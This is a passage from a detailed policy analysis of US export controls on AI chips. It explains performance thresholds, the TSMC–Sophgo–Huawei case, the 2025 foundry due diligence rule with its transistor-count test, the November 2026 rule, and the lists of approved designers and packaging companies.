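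Nvidia's H100 is far above both limits. Nvidia advertises up to 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. The regulations use the rate without this shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. The TPP is then 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

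The density limit leaves little room for chips with a TPP just below 4,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,790 would need more than 809 square millimetres of silicon to stay under the limit of 5.92, making it about as large as the H100 but less than a third as fast. It could still need a licence under a lower tier, 3A090.b.

A foundry needs to know how the designer will configure a finished chip to work out its TPP, because the layout file contains the circuits but does not show which of them will be enabled after manufacture. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just low enough to avoid both tiers, although the US government separately imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025. Analysts believe that it uses the same die as the H100 with much of its computing power switched off. If so, the same set of masks produces chips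 on both sides of the threshold.

### Taiwanese and South Korean law

The foundries' home governments have export laws too, but these add little to the American rules on AI chips. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export goods on a government list of strategic high-tech items. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the companies that exporters need special permission to supply with such goods.

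Advanced AI chips are not yet on the list of goods. In October 2026 Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that the government planned to add them, along with AI servers, but he gave no date. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*, which relays the interview, reports that Taiwan does not currently treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. The change would make such exports a crime.

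South Korea also requires permits for a list of strategic items, which largely follows international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar decisions require consensus among members, including Russia, so the group has not adopted the American thresholds for AI chips. South Korean law does not appear to set its own. A separate law on industrial technology restricts the transfer abroad of designated "national core technologies", which include advanced chipmaking processes. That law protects Samsung's chipmaking knowledge but has little effect on how Samsung's customers use their chips.

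For now, an American feature mandate would therefore depend on American law alone in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, and at Samsung's plants in Korea. If Taiwan adopts its planned rules, its own prosecutors and customs officers could investigate a violation at the factory. That would help a mandate too, because someone would have to check what the foundry did.

### What Sophgo ordered

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. After the 2020 rule ended Huawei's orders at TSMC, its legal options were Chinese foundries, which had far less capacity and experience at advanced nodes.

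Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, could still order from TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes it as an ally of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. Mezha's *TSMC faces $1 billion fine for unknowingly supplying chips to Huawei* notes that it specialised in tensor processors, which are used for AI. An order for a large AI die therefore fitted its business.

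According to TechSpot, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei gave its chip designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) gave the same account in a letter to BIS. The committee called Sophgo a front company for Huawei and wrote that Sophgo had ordered the wafers in 2023 and 2024 as if the chips were its own products. Sophgo denied in October 2024 that it had ever done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

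Nobody has published the order documents, so it isn't known what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance. If Sophgo declared a TPP below the thresholds, the advanced computing rule would not have required a licence. The committee's letter says only that, before 2025, Chinese companies or their fronts could lie to foundries about a chip's specifications and final user.

The real figure was probably above the limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the Ascend 910C, which contains two of these dies, at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives the chip a TPP of 780 × 16 = 12,480, or 6,240 for each die. If those figures are right, a single die exceeded the 4,800 limit before it was packaged, and TSMC would have needed a licence to send it to any Chinese company, whether or not that company was on the Entity List.

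### What TechInsights found

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, according to Taiwan News. Analysts can often identify a die's foundry by stripping the die layer by layer and measuring its transistors and wires, because each company's process produces characteristic dimensions. According to the select committee's letter, the 910C also contains TSMC-made dies.

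Two people told Reuters that the die matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo (*TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, BusinessWorld, April 2025).

In the Reuters report, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies of this design, most of which probably went to Huawei. SemiAnalysis valued the wafers at roughly $500 million, and the select committee adopted that figure.

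The two estimates are consistent. The 7 nm wafers used for these dies cost very roughly $10,000 each, so $500 million would buy about 50,000. Getting three million dies from them would require 60 usable dies per wafer, which is plausible for a large processor. This agreement is reassuring but doesn't confirm either estimate, since both rest on assumptions about what Huawei received. If every die had worked and gone into a 910C, Huawei would have had enough for 1.5 million processors.

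The $500 million order was about 0.3% of TSMC's combined revenue for 2023 and 2024, which was about $160 billion. Anyone screening for unusual customers by order size would have had little reason to flag Sophgo.

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with chips at 7 nm or below that they could use for AI, according to Taiwan News. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. According to the committee's letter, TSMC has since cut ties with other companies over similar concerns, and as far as the committee knows, TSMC and other foundries have followed the due diligence rule since it took effect.

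### The penalty that has not arrived

The $1 billion figure comes from the April 2025 Reuters story, in which two people familiar with the matter said TSMC might have to pay that much or more to settle the investigation. BIS had not announced a fine. US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, so $1 billion would be the maximum for $500 million of wafers. This is consistent with the SemiAnalysis estimate.

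Normally BIS would send TSMC a proposed charging letter listing the dates and values of the alleged violations and the penalty it sought. TSMC would then have 30 days to respond. BIS had taken no formal action at the time of the Reuters story. TSMC's spokesperson, Nina Kao, said that the company had always complied with the regulations, had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department.

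In August 2026 the select committee still wrote of a "potential" $1 billion penalty, and as of early December 2026 neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced a charge, a settlement or a fine. BIS generally has five years from a violation to bring a civil case, so it could still act on orders from 2023 and 2024 as late as 2028 or 2029.

Earlier settlements suggest that a fine could be well below the maximum. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, about 27% of the value of the $1.1 billion of hard drives it had sent Huawei, and Bosch's penalty was half the value of its sales. At those rates TSMC would owe roughly $135 million to $250 million. The fine could be higher, because BIS might treat AI processors as more serious than hard drives or phone sensors, and Bosch had the advantage of reporting itself.

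Even the full $1 billion would be less than 2% of what TSMC plans to spend on plants and equipment in 2026. The investigation may have hurt TSMC more through lost Chinese customers and stricter rules for the whole industry. Because BIS has been silent for so long, a foundry deciding whether to examine its customers closely cannot be sure what penalty it would face for not doing so.

### What TSMC could have known

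TSMC's possible liability depends on what it knew, and the two applicable rules require different knowledge. Under the Huawei rule, TSMC had to know, or have good reason to suspect, that the dies were for Huawei. Nobody has published evidence that it did. Under the advanced computing rule, the "knowledge" test covered only the destination and the customer's headquarters, and TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. The rule's text did not apply that test to the chip's performance. If the die exceeded the performance threshold, Sophgo's false statement would not obviously excuse TSMC, although BIS could reduce the penalty because of it.

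Some of the relevant facts were in TSMC's own records:

- It knew the customer, the node, the size of each die and the number of wafers.
- It held the full layout file and the masks.
- It could have compared the volume of the order with the number of AI processors that Sophgo was selling under its own name.
- It had made Huawei's earlier Ascend 910 before the 2020 cut-off, so it may also have had an old Huawei layout to compare with Sophgo's, though the newer die was a different design.

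Since October 2023, BIS had advised foundries to treat any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a "red flag", whatever performance the customer claimed. The foundry then had to investigate, and to consult BIS or apply for a licence if doubts remained.

But a foundry that delivers bare dies may never see the memory. BIS later acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the 3A090 threshold, so the warning did not help with those orders.

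TSMC could not observe who had drawn the layout before Sophgo sent it, or where the dies went after Sophgo received them. It also could not easily check the declared performance. BIS accepts that performance is hard to assess from a design file, and notes that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing the file at all. Designers have good commercial reasons for such terms, since their competitors use the same foundry.

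A Chinese AI company's large orders for 7 nm AI dies were reason enough to ask hard questions about performance. Huawei's involvement was much better hidden. TechInsights found it by buying the finished product and taking it apart. TSMC could have paid for the same check, but only after the processors were on sale.

BIS blamed the gap on its reliance on customers' descriptions of their chips. It responded with a rule based instead on the node and the number of transistors, which a foundry can establish for itself or with the packaging company.

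## The 2025 due diligence rule and its transistor test

After the Sophgo affair, BIS wrote a rule that requires a foundry to measure the number of transistors in its customer's chip. It published the rule on 16 January 2025 and gave companies until 31 January to comply. The rule is the closest thing in current law to the inspection that a feature mandate would need, although the number of transistors has no connection to governance features.

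### The presumption

The rule covers "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". These are logic chips, which compute rather than store data, that are made at the 16/14 nm node or any newer one, or that have non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, current runs along the flat surface of the silicon. In a non-planar one, it runs through a raised fin or a stack of sheets surrounded by the gate, which reduces leakage. Most foundries adopted fins at 16 or 14 nm, so the two conditions mostly cover the same chips. But node names are partly marketing, and the transistor condition stops a foundry from escaping the rule by renaming a process. It also covers older nodes that used fins, such as Intel's 22 nm process.

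This net is very wide. It catches AI processors, but also current phone and laptop processors, network switches, driver-assistance computers and many cryptocurrency-mining chips.

A foundry or packaging company that wants to export one of these chips, or transfer it within a foreign country, must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that it was designed for data centres. The second presumption prevents the company from using the exemption for weaker chips not designed or marketed for data centres. A distributor holding the same chip doesn't have to make these presumptions and can go by the chip's actual performance.

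The presumption also stops applying once the chip is inside a server or another computer with its own export classification. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this mostly limits the rule to shipments from a foundry to a designer or a packaging company. The presumption applies even to shipments within one country, such as when TSMC sends dies from Hsinchu to a packaging company in Kaohsiung, also in Taiwan.

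Before 2025 a foundry could usually accept the customer's classification of a chip unless something about the order looked wrong. Under the presumption, the foundry must treat the chip as an AI processor until someone the US government trusts, who may be the customer, provides evidence that it isn't one.

### Three ways to overcome it

The foundry can rely on the designer if the designer is approved or authorized. BIS lists approved designers by name and accepts authorized designers for a time on condition of reporting. The designer supplies a datasheet, or another statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that the chip is outside 3A090.a. The rule's preamble reads as if the designer's status were sufficient, but the operative text, Note 1 to category 3A090.a, also requires the datasheet.

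For a phone processor from Qualcomm, an approved designer, this is simple. Qualcomm sends the datasheet and TSMC ships the chip. For Nvidia's AI processors, an accurate datasheet would confirm the presumption. These chips move under licence exceptions, which are standing permissions that replace individual licences. The most useful one, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets private companies outside China and the other D:5 countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, provided no parent company is in those countries. For 3A090.a chips, the 2025 rule limited this exception to those from approved or authorized designers. A designer with neither status therefore had more trouble both with real AI chips and with chips that were only presumed to be AI chips.

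The foundry can also overcome the presumption by packaging the die itself at a plant outside Macau and the D:5 countries, regardless of who designed it. It then knows everything in the package and can attest that the total transistor count is below a limit.

Otherwise, an approved packaging company can give the same attestation. BIS listed 24 such companies, including ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. It looked for companies that already handled these chips and had headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries, then vetted each one with the other export control agencies. Other packaging companies can apply unless they or their ultimate parent have headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

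If an untrusted designer sends its dies to an unlisted packaging company, no party recognised by the rule can confirm the transistor count, so the presumption stands however small the chip is. A 16 nm controller with 2 billion transistors would be presumed to be a data-centre AI processor. Although the provision looks absurd for that chip, without it a customer could order small dies and have a friendly packaging company join several together.

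### The count and its limits

The rule's formula for one die is short:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

Transistor density is the number of transistors the foundry *can* fit into a square millimetre at that node, and die area is measured in square millimetres. The foundry or packaging company then adds up the transistor counts of the dies in the package to get the "aggregated approximated transistor count".

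At an illustrative density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres has 25 billion transistors. Packaged alone, it is below the basic limit of 30 billion, so the attestation succeeds. Two such dies in one package have 50 billion, so the attestation fails. A foundry that sells bare dies cannot make the attestation itself, because the same wafer could supply both products.

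The formula overestimates the count in most cases, because no designer fills every part of a die as densely as the process allows. Input and output circuits are sparse, and wiring limits how closely transistors can be packed. For borderline chips, the rule therefore lets the foundry or packaging company estimate the count by running standard design verification tools on the layout file. A 320-square-millimetre die that fails by the formula at 32 billion transistors would pass if the tools found 24 billion.

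Counting transistors this way is much easier than finding out what they do, because each one appears in the layout as a recognisable shape where one layer crosses another. But it requires analysing the customer's file, which some contracts may forbid. The formula needs only the node and the area, which the foundry already knows.

The limits depend on the shipment date and on whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory.

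| Shipment completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, if read literally |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The drop in 2028 is probably a drafting mistake. The text sets the limit at 35 billion transistors for shipments completed "in 2027" and 40 billion for those "in 2029 or thereafter", but doesn't mention 2028. Read literally, it would let a foundry ship a 33-billion-transistor laptop processor in December 2027, require the foundry to presume that the same processor was an AI chip in January 2028, and let it ship the processor again in January 2029.

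The paragraph of Note 1 that restates the presumption contains a worse error. It applies the presumption to chips whose transistor count is "below" 30 billion, where the preamble has "exceeding". Taken alone, that paragraph would cover small chips and exempt large ones. The rest of the note makes the intention clear, so the error is unlikely to confuse any foundry for long, but the test depends on this threshold. BIS left the error in place when it amended Note 1 in April 2026, changing only some dates elsewhere in the note.

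### Why the old warning sign was too weak

The transistor test replaced the earlier red flag for orders of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. That threshold was too high and easy to avoid. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a packaging company to combine it with others, so the foundry would never see anything that triggered the warning.

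The new rule lowers the transistor limit and counts transistors in the finished package, so splitting a processor into smaller dies no longer helps it stay under the limit. A chip can also now raise suspicion without HBM. From 2027, HBM affects only how high the limit is.

The legal effect also differs, because any customer could resolve a red flag with an adequate answer, whereas only evidence from a company the rule treats as trusted can overcome the presumption.

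The rule would have covered the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. A 7 nm process fits roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 333 square millimetres. The Huawei die was far larger. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorized designer, so TSMC would have needed a licence whatever Sophgo told it about performance.

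### How well the test sorts chips

A transistor count is a rough guide to performance. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 per billion transistors. At that ratio, the 25-billion-transistor die in the example above would have a TPP of about 4,950. It would pass the transistor test but still be a 3A090.a chip, because its TPP would be over the 4,800 threshold.

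The test fails here even though the formula overestimates transistor counts. If the die held only two-thirds as many transistors, its TPP would be about 3,300 and its performance density about 13, so 3A090.a would still cover it under the alternative criterion of 1,600 TPP and a performance density of 5.92. At the same ratio of TPP to transistors, a processor with just over 8 billion transistors could meet that criterion.

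BIS argues that a chip under the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That is a reasonable description of what companies sell. AI chip designers build the largest dies they can because moving data between chips is slow and uses energy, and a cluster of small chips needs more memory, boards and networking for the same work. But a buyer that cannot get large chips may accept the inefficiency, and the rule would not alert a foundry to an order for very many small AI dies, each packaged separately.

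Passing the test removes the presumption that a chip is 3A090.a, but it doesn't change the chip's legal category. A foundry that knew the true performance would still have to treat the chip as 3A090.a. A customer would therefore have to deceive the foundry as well as keep the die small, and the other warning signs would still apply.

Errors in the opposite direction are more common. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors by Apple's count, more than the H100. Apple is an approved designer and can supply a datasheet. A designer without that status cannot do this for a similar product, and neither the foundry nor an approved packaging company can truthfully attest that the count is below the limit. The designer must apply for approval, become authorized if its country allows, or leave it to the foundry to comply with whatever licence requirement applies.

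This problem will grow as nodes advance, because the limits are fixed numbers while transistor density keeps rising. The table shows the die area at which a single-die chip reaches each limit, for a range of illustrative densities.

| Transistors per square millimetre | 30 billion | 35 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 600 mm² | 700 mm² | 800 mm² |
| 100 million | 300 mm² | 350 mm² | 400 mm² |
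| 200 million | 150 mm² | 175 mm² | 200 mm² |
| 300 million | 100 mm² | 117 mm² | 133 mm² |

Phone processors are usually about 100 to 130 square millimetres. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre they are far below the limit, but at 300 million, roughly what a 2 nm process might offer, a phone processor of 110 square millimetres would have 33 billion transistors. Phones do not use HBM, so this processor would fail the test in 2026 but pass in 2027, when the limit rises for chips without HBM. The increases for such chips are probably meant for products like this one, but they total a third over four years, which is less than one or two new nodes can add to density.

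### The industry's position

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American trade body for chip companies, filed comments on the rule in March 2025. SIA (2025) says it represents more than 99% of the American industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of the non-American firms. Its members design chips, make wafers and package them, so the rule affects them differently. An established designer on the approved list benefits because its datasheets now carry weight that a new competitor's do not. Foundries and packaging companies get a clear test instead of a duty to judge their customers' honesty, but they also take on the paperwork and the risk of a false attestation.

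The association was commenting on a rule that already applied. BIS may issue export rules without prior consultation, and companies had to comply six weeks before the comment period closed on 14 March. BIS presented the rule as a response to industry requests for more detailed guidance on checking whether a chip exceeds the thresholds. The rule does provide that guidance, since a foundry can apply the transistor test with two numbers from its own records and a list of what is in the package.

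The rule's cost is harder to judge. BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 more submissions connected with licence exceptions. It estimated that the submissions would take 385 hours in all, or less than 14 minutes each, which looks low for work that includes questionnaires about a customer's legitimacy and the other parties to a deal. The estimate also leaves out what a delay costs a small designer that has paid for masks and is waiting for its first chips. But BIS pointed out that designers from Taiwan and the allied countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and these designers could keep ordering without a licence if they accepted reporting. The burden falls mainly on companies from other countries and on new companies, wherever they are based.

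A test of actual performance would sort chips more accurately, but the foundry would again depend on the designer for the figures, which is how the earlier system failed. A less accurate test that the foundry can check is probably better for this purpose, provided that honest designers can get mistakes corrected quickly. They are supposed to do this by getting approval from BIS, so much depends on how quickly BIS grants it.

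### The doubt over the rule's force

A presumption about a chip's category has little effect unless that category carries a licence requirement. Two rules published a day apart in January 2025 were meant to work together. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world, and the due diligence rule placed every doubtful chip in 3A090.a. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the paragraph containing the worldwide requirement "works in conjunction with" Note 1.

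Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The due diligence rule stayed in force, but the licence requirement that would have given it worldwide reach never operated in practice.

Suppose that in September 2025 a little-known company in Singapore ordered a 500-square-millimetre 5 nm die for delivery there, and nothing in its records showed a Chinese owner. The die would fail the transistor test, so TSMC would have to presume that it was a 3A090.a chip. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, TSMC would then have needed a licence or an exception. Without that rule, no licence requirement clearly applied to Singapore, so TSMC would have had to classify the chip as an AI processor but could then have shipped it. The presumption still restricted sales to openly Chinese companies, because older controls covered those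 sales. It was weakest against front companies in third countries, although BIS had given them as its reason for writing the presumption.

BIS had one other way to stop such an order. The due diligence rule confirmed its authority to notify a company individually that particular foreign-made goods fall under US law and need a licence. The Commerce Department had already sent TSMC this kind of notice in November 2024. But the government can do this only when it has noticed a problem, so it could not stop an order from a front company that had escaped its attention.

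Even the older controls were uncertain. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced narrower requirements in the regulations with a worldwide one, and BIS left that text in place while promising not to enforce it. According to National Law Review, BIS later clarified that certain earlier controls on advanced computing remained in effect. BIS was still issuing guidance on 31 May 2026, more than a year after announcing that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" over which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid because they restated earlier guidance. The worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule also came from the AI Diffusion Rule, so it was unclear whether US law covered a die going from Taiwan to Singapore.

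BIS clearly regarded the due diligence rule as still in force. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), effective on 7 April, moved one of the rule's deadlines, in Note 1, from 13 April to 31 December 2026 to give designers more time to apply for approval and BIS more time to process the applications. Yet the same document described the presumption by citing the paragraph with the worldwide licence requirement, eleven months after BIS had said that it would not enforce that requirement.

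The House Select Committee on China believed foundries were keeping to the rule anyway when its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to BIS on 6 August 2026. If they were, the legal doubt did less damage than it might have. TSMC had reasons to be careful whatever the exact legal position, including the open investigation over Sophgo. But a foundry that wasn't under such an investigation, or was short of customers, might have read the same text less cautiously.

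Eighteen months passed between the announcement and a replacement. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares BIS to a man throwing out a working toaster before buying another.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS released the replacement on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. In its press release, BIS (2026) unusually stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Most of the rule concerns remote access to chips, but it makes two important changes for foundries.

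It gives the presumption its own licence requirement. A foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The requirement is in section 744.23 of the regulations, separate from the paragraph that held the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which BIS has repealed. In the example of the Singaporean company, TSMC would need a licence wherever it sent the dies, even if the finished chips were delivered to France.

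The rule also narrows the use of transistor counts. Under the 2025 text, any designer in the world could overcome the presumption with an attestation from the foundry or an approved packaging company. The November rule takes that possibility away from some designers according to their country, and the sources describe the group differently:

- The rule's own summary, by the Bureau of Industry and Security, refers to designers located in destinations that face a licence requirement for advanced AI chips.
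- National Law Review counts any designer based in one of the five newly controlled countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) or in a country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, and any designer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. It says that both attestation routes are gone for them, though later in the same article it describes the routes as narrowed.
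- Morrison Foerster agrees that the designer's location or its parent's headquarters decides the matter, and specifies that the change concerns designers that are neither approved nor authorized.

These descriptions agree on most countries. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that the United States considers a concern for national security and missile technology, and most of them already faced a licence requirement for AI chips. The difference matters most for Israel, which is in D:4 but also in A:6, a list of countries with somewhat better standing. The earlier licence requirement for D:4 countries excluded those also in A:5 or A:6. Israeli designers could still use the transistor test for small chips under the summary's wording if the new rule keeps that exclusion, but they would lose it under National Law Review's wording.

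Both readings give the same result for a genuine AI chip. Holland & Knight points out that Israel is not among the countries whose designers can be authorized. An Israeli designer of 3A090.a chips must therefore be approved, or the foundry must get a licence. The firm expected immediate disruption for such designers, and some shipments stopped in November.

The table sets out the position for different designers, following National Law Review's account of the countries.

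| Designer | Chip outside 3A090.a | Chip in 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized | Datasheet overcomes the presumption | No licence needed on account of the designer; rules on destination and customer still apply |
| Neither, and with no link to the listed countries | Transistor attestation still available | Licence for every destination |
| Neither, and located in or owned from a listed country | Attestation no longer available; licence needed, or approval if eligible | Licence for every destination |

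The last row is a large change for Chinese designers. Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor has 19 billion transistors on 109 square millimetres, by the company's figures, and no plausible use in a data centre. Under the 2025 rule it could pass if the foundry or an approved packaging company packaged it. Now a foundry must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip, and Xiaomi cannot become an approved or authorized designer because its headquarters are in China. Read this way, the rule has turned a control on AI processors into a licence requirement for nearly every Chinese logic chip at 16 nm and below that a foreign foundry makes with American tools.

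The change also affects the packaging companies that BIS approved. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews, describes the approved-packager route as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries, and reports concern that narrowing it will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. Six of the 24 companies on the 2025 list are Korean. Their approved status mattered most to designers that had no such status themselves, and many of those designers can no longer use the route.

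According to the report, the aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through paper companies abroad. The change suits that aim because a paper company might have passed the transistor test by keeping each die small, which the H100 arithmetic above shows is possible. For designers in the listed countries, BIS now relies on vetting the company rather than accepting a measurement of the chip.

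The rule also requires foreign foundries to look further behind their customers than before, with robust checks on whether anyone in a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS interprets broadly an existing control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in those countries. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's view is that the control has always covered chips such a company bought indirectly, so a foundry that sold to a front company may have broken it even if the chips never went to China. BIS advises companies that read the control more narrowly to report their own violations.

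The remote-access part of the rule has less to do with foundries. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will give Chinese or other D:5 companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. This equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. The limit can apply to several linked data centres together, and to chips already installed if their use changes later. Data centres that already provided such access had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the operator files a report.

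BIS will accept comments on the whole rule until 19 January 2027. It is an interim final rule, so it applies in the meantime, as the due diligence rule did.

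## Approved and authorized chip designers

Since the November 2026 rule took effect, a foundry has needed a licence to ship an AI chip anywhere unless the chip's designer is approved or authorized. BIS publishes a list of approved designers. Authorized designers are not listed, but they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries and agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS. Both routes filter customers by how much the US government trusts them to describe their chips truthfully, and a foundry can apply the filter without inspecting their designs.

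### The first 33 names

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed 33 approved designers in the January 2025 rule. They include Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Broadcom and Cerebras, which design most AI chips. Others, such as Apple, Qualcomm and Cisco, mainly design phone, laptop or network processors, which the rule also covers at 16 nm and below. Boeing, Raytheon and L3Harris are defence contractors that need chips for their own equipment. Block, known for its Square payment terminals, designs bitcoin-mining chips at a leading node.

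Seven of the 33 companies on the list have their headquarters outside the United States: MediaTek and Realtek in Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi in Japan, and Infineon, Nokia and NXP in Europe. BAE Systems, Inc., also on the list, is the American arm of a British company. The list has few start-ups and no South Korean or Israeli companies. It omits Groq and SambaNova, two American designers of AI chips.

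OpenAI is developing its AI chip with Broadcom. If Broadcom counts as the designer, TSMC can treat the chip as coming from an approved company, but if OpenAI does, OpenAI needs its own approved or authorized status. The January 2025 rule added five definitions to the export regulations, but none for "designer".

The End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury, decides who is on the list. For the first list, its member agencies considered:

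- the company's compliance with export controls, and any damaging information, such as doubts about who owns it
- whether it had a long history of buying advanced chips
- the volume and nature of its trade in chips
- where it has its headquarters and main operations
- its ability to guard against the misuse and diversion of computing resources

A start-up can't show a long history of buying advanced chips, which may explain why the list consists mostly of large, established companies. For new applicants, the regulation drops purchasing history as a factor and adds the company's relationships with other firms, the possible need for a site visit, and the quality of export controls in its home country. But the preamble commits the committee to using the original factors for later decisions too, so a newcomer may still be at a disadvantage.

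An applicant must tell BIS about its ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces. It must also list the advanced chips it expects to design, with their performance, export classification and intended uses. Someone with authority to bind the company signs a certificate of compliance, and the company agrees to let US officials inspect its premises. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can't apply, because BIS thinks they could face pressure to give foundries false information.

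It is less clear whether designers of small chips can apply. The preamble describes applicants as companies that plan to produce 3A090.a chips, while the regulation allows any company that has designed chips, or has credible plans to do so, to apply. A company that is refused faces no new licence requirement as a result and can apply again.

An approved company must tell the committee promptly about any material change to what it submitted, and must ask BIS to modify its listing if control of the company changes. The government can suspend or revoke a listing. BIS appears to have chosen the first 33 companies itself, using information the government already had, so Nvidia and the others may never have signed the certificate or agreed to inspections.

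### The packaging list

The separate list of 24 approved packaging companies includes the foundries TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC. BIS has no list of approved foundries. A foundry that packages its own dies outside Macau and the D:5 countries can attest to their transistor count without being on any list. Approval matters to TSMC, Samsung and Intel when they package dies made by another company, as Intel would if it assembled chips from TSMC dies.

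Intel and IBM are on both the designer and packaging lists. Samsung and TSMC are only on the packaging list, though Samsung designs its own phone processors. Companies on only that list can attest to transistor counts but not to the performance of chips they designed.

The packaging list also includes HT Micron of Brazil and KESM Industries of Malaysia, although exporters have needed a licence since November to send AI chips to either country. No account of the November rule mentions removing the two companies from the list. BIS can therefore accept transistor counts from companies in countries where it considers AI chips at risk of diversion.

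### Authorized designers and the foundry's reports

To be authorized, a designer must meet three conditions:

- Its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5. A:1 consists of most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and A:5 is a list of close partners that includes Japan, South Korea and most of the European Union.
- It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country and has no ultimate parent with headquarters there.
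- It has agreed to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry must pass on to BIS.

American companies that are not on the approved list can probably use this route too, since the United States belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Israel and Singapore do not belong to it and are not in A:5. Taiwan is not a member either, but BIS named it separately. Many of the designers that order from TSMC are based in Taiwan, and leaving them out would have disrupted much of the industry.

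The foundry reports on its authorized customers every quarter, within 30 days of the quarter's end. The report includes the designer's name, address and contact person, and the product name, model number and quantity sold of each chip that is in 3A090.a or presumed to be. The report for November 2026 to January 2027, due around the end of February, will be the first to cover sales made under the November rule.

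With each report the foundry must include a vetting form of 21 yes-or-no questions, on which "yes" is always the worrying answer:

| Part of the form | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company is genuine | 7 | No website; a phone number from a different country than the address; public records that contradict its claimed size |
| US lists of restricted parties | 3 | A match for its name or address; senior managers who also work for a listed company |
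| Other companies involved | 3 | A parent or subsidiary with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country |
| General warning signs | 8 | An order too large for the company; payment from an uninvolved third country; a price above the market rate |

The foundry can still go ahead after a "yes" if it records how it resolved the point. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag that it must investigate first. Most of the questions are about paperwork, which a competent front company can prepare in advance. The question about order size is harder to evade because the foundry itself knows the quantity.

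The reports let BIS compare a designer's orders across foundries, which a single foundry can't do. A designer could split its orders between TSMC and Samsung so that neither order looked unusual, and only BIS would see the total. BIS chose to collect the information from foundries because so few companies can make 3A090.a chips, while many more design them. The reports and the vetting form give a chip's product name and export category, but nothing else about what it contains.

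### The deadline and the 180 days

BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. Under the 2025 text, a designer that met the three conditions was authorized until 13 April 2026 without applying. After that date, it would also need to have applied for approved status, and its authorization would end 180 days after it applied.

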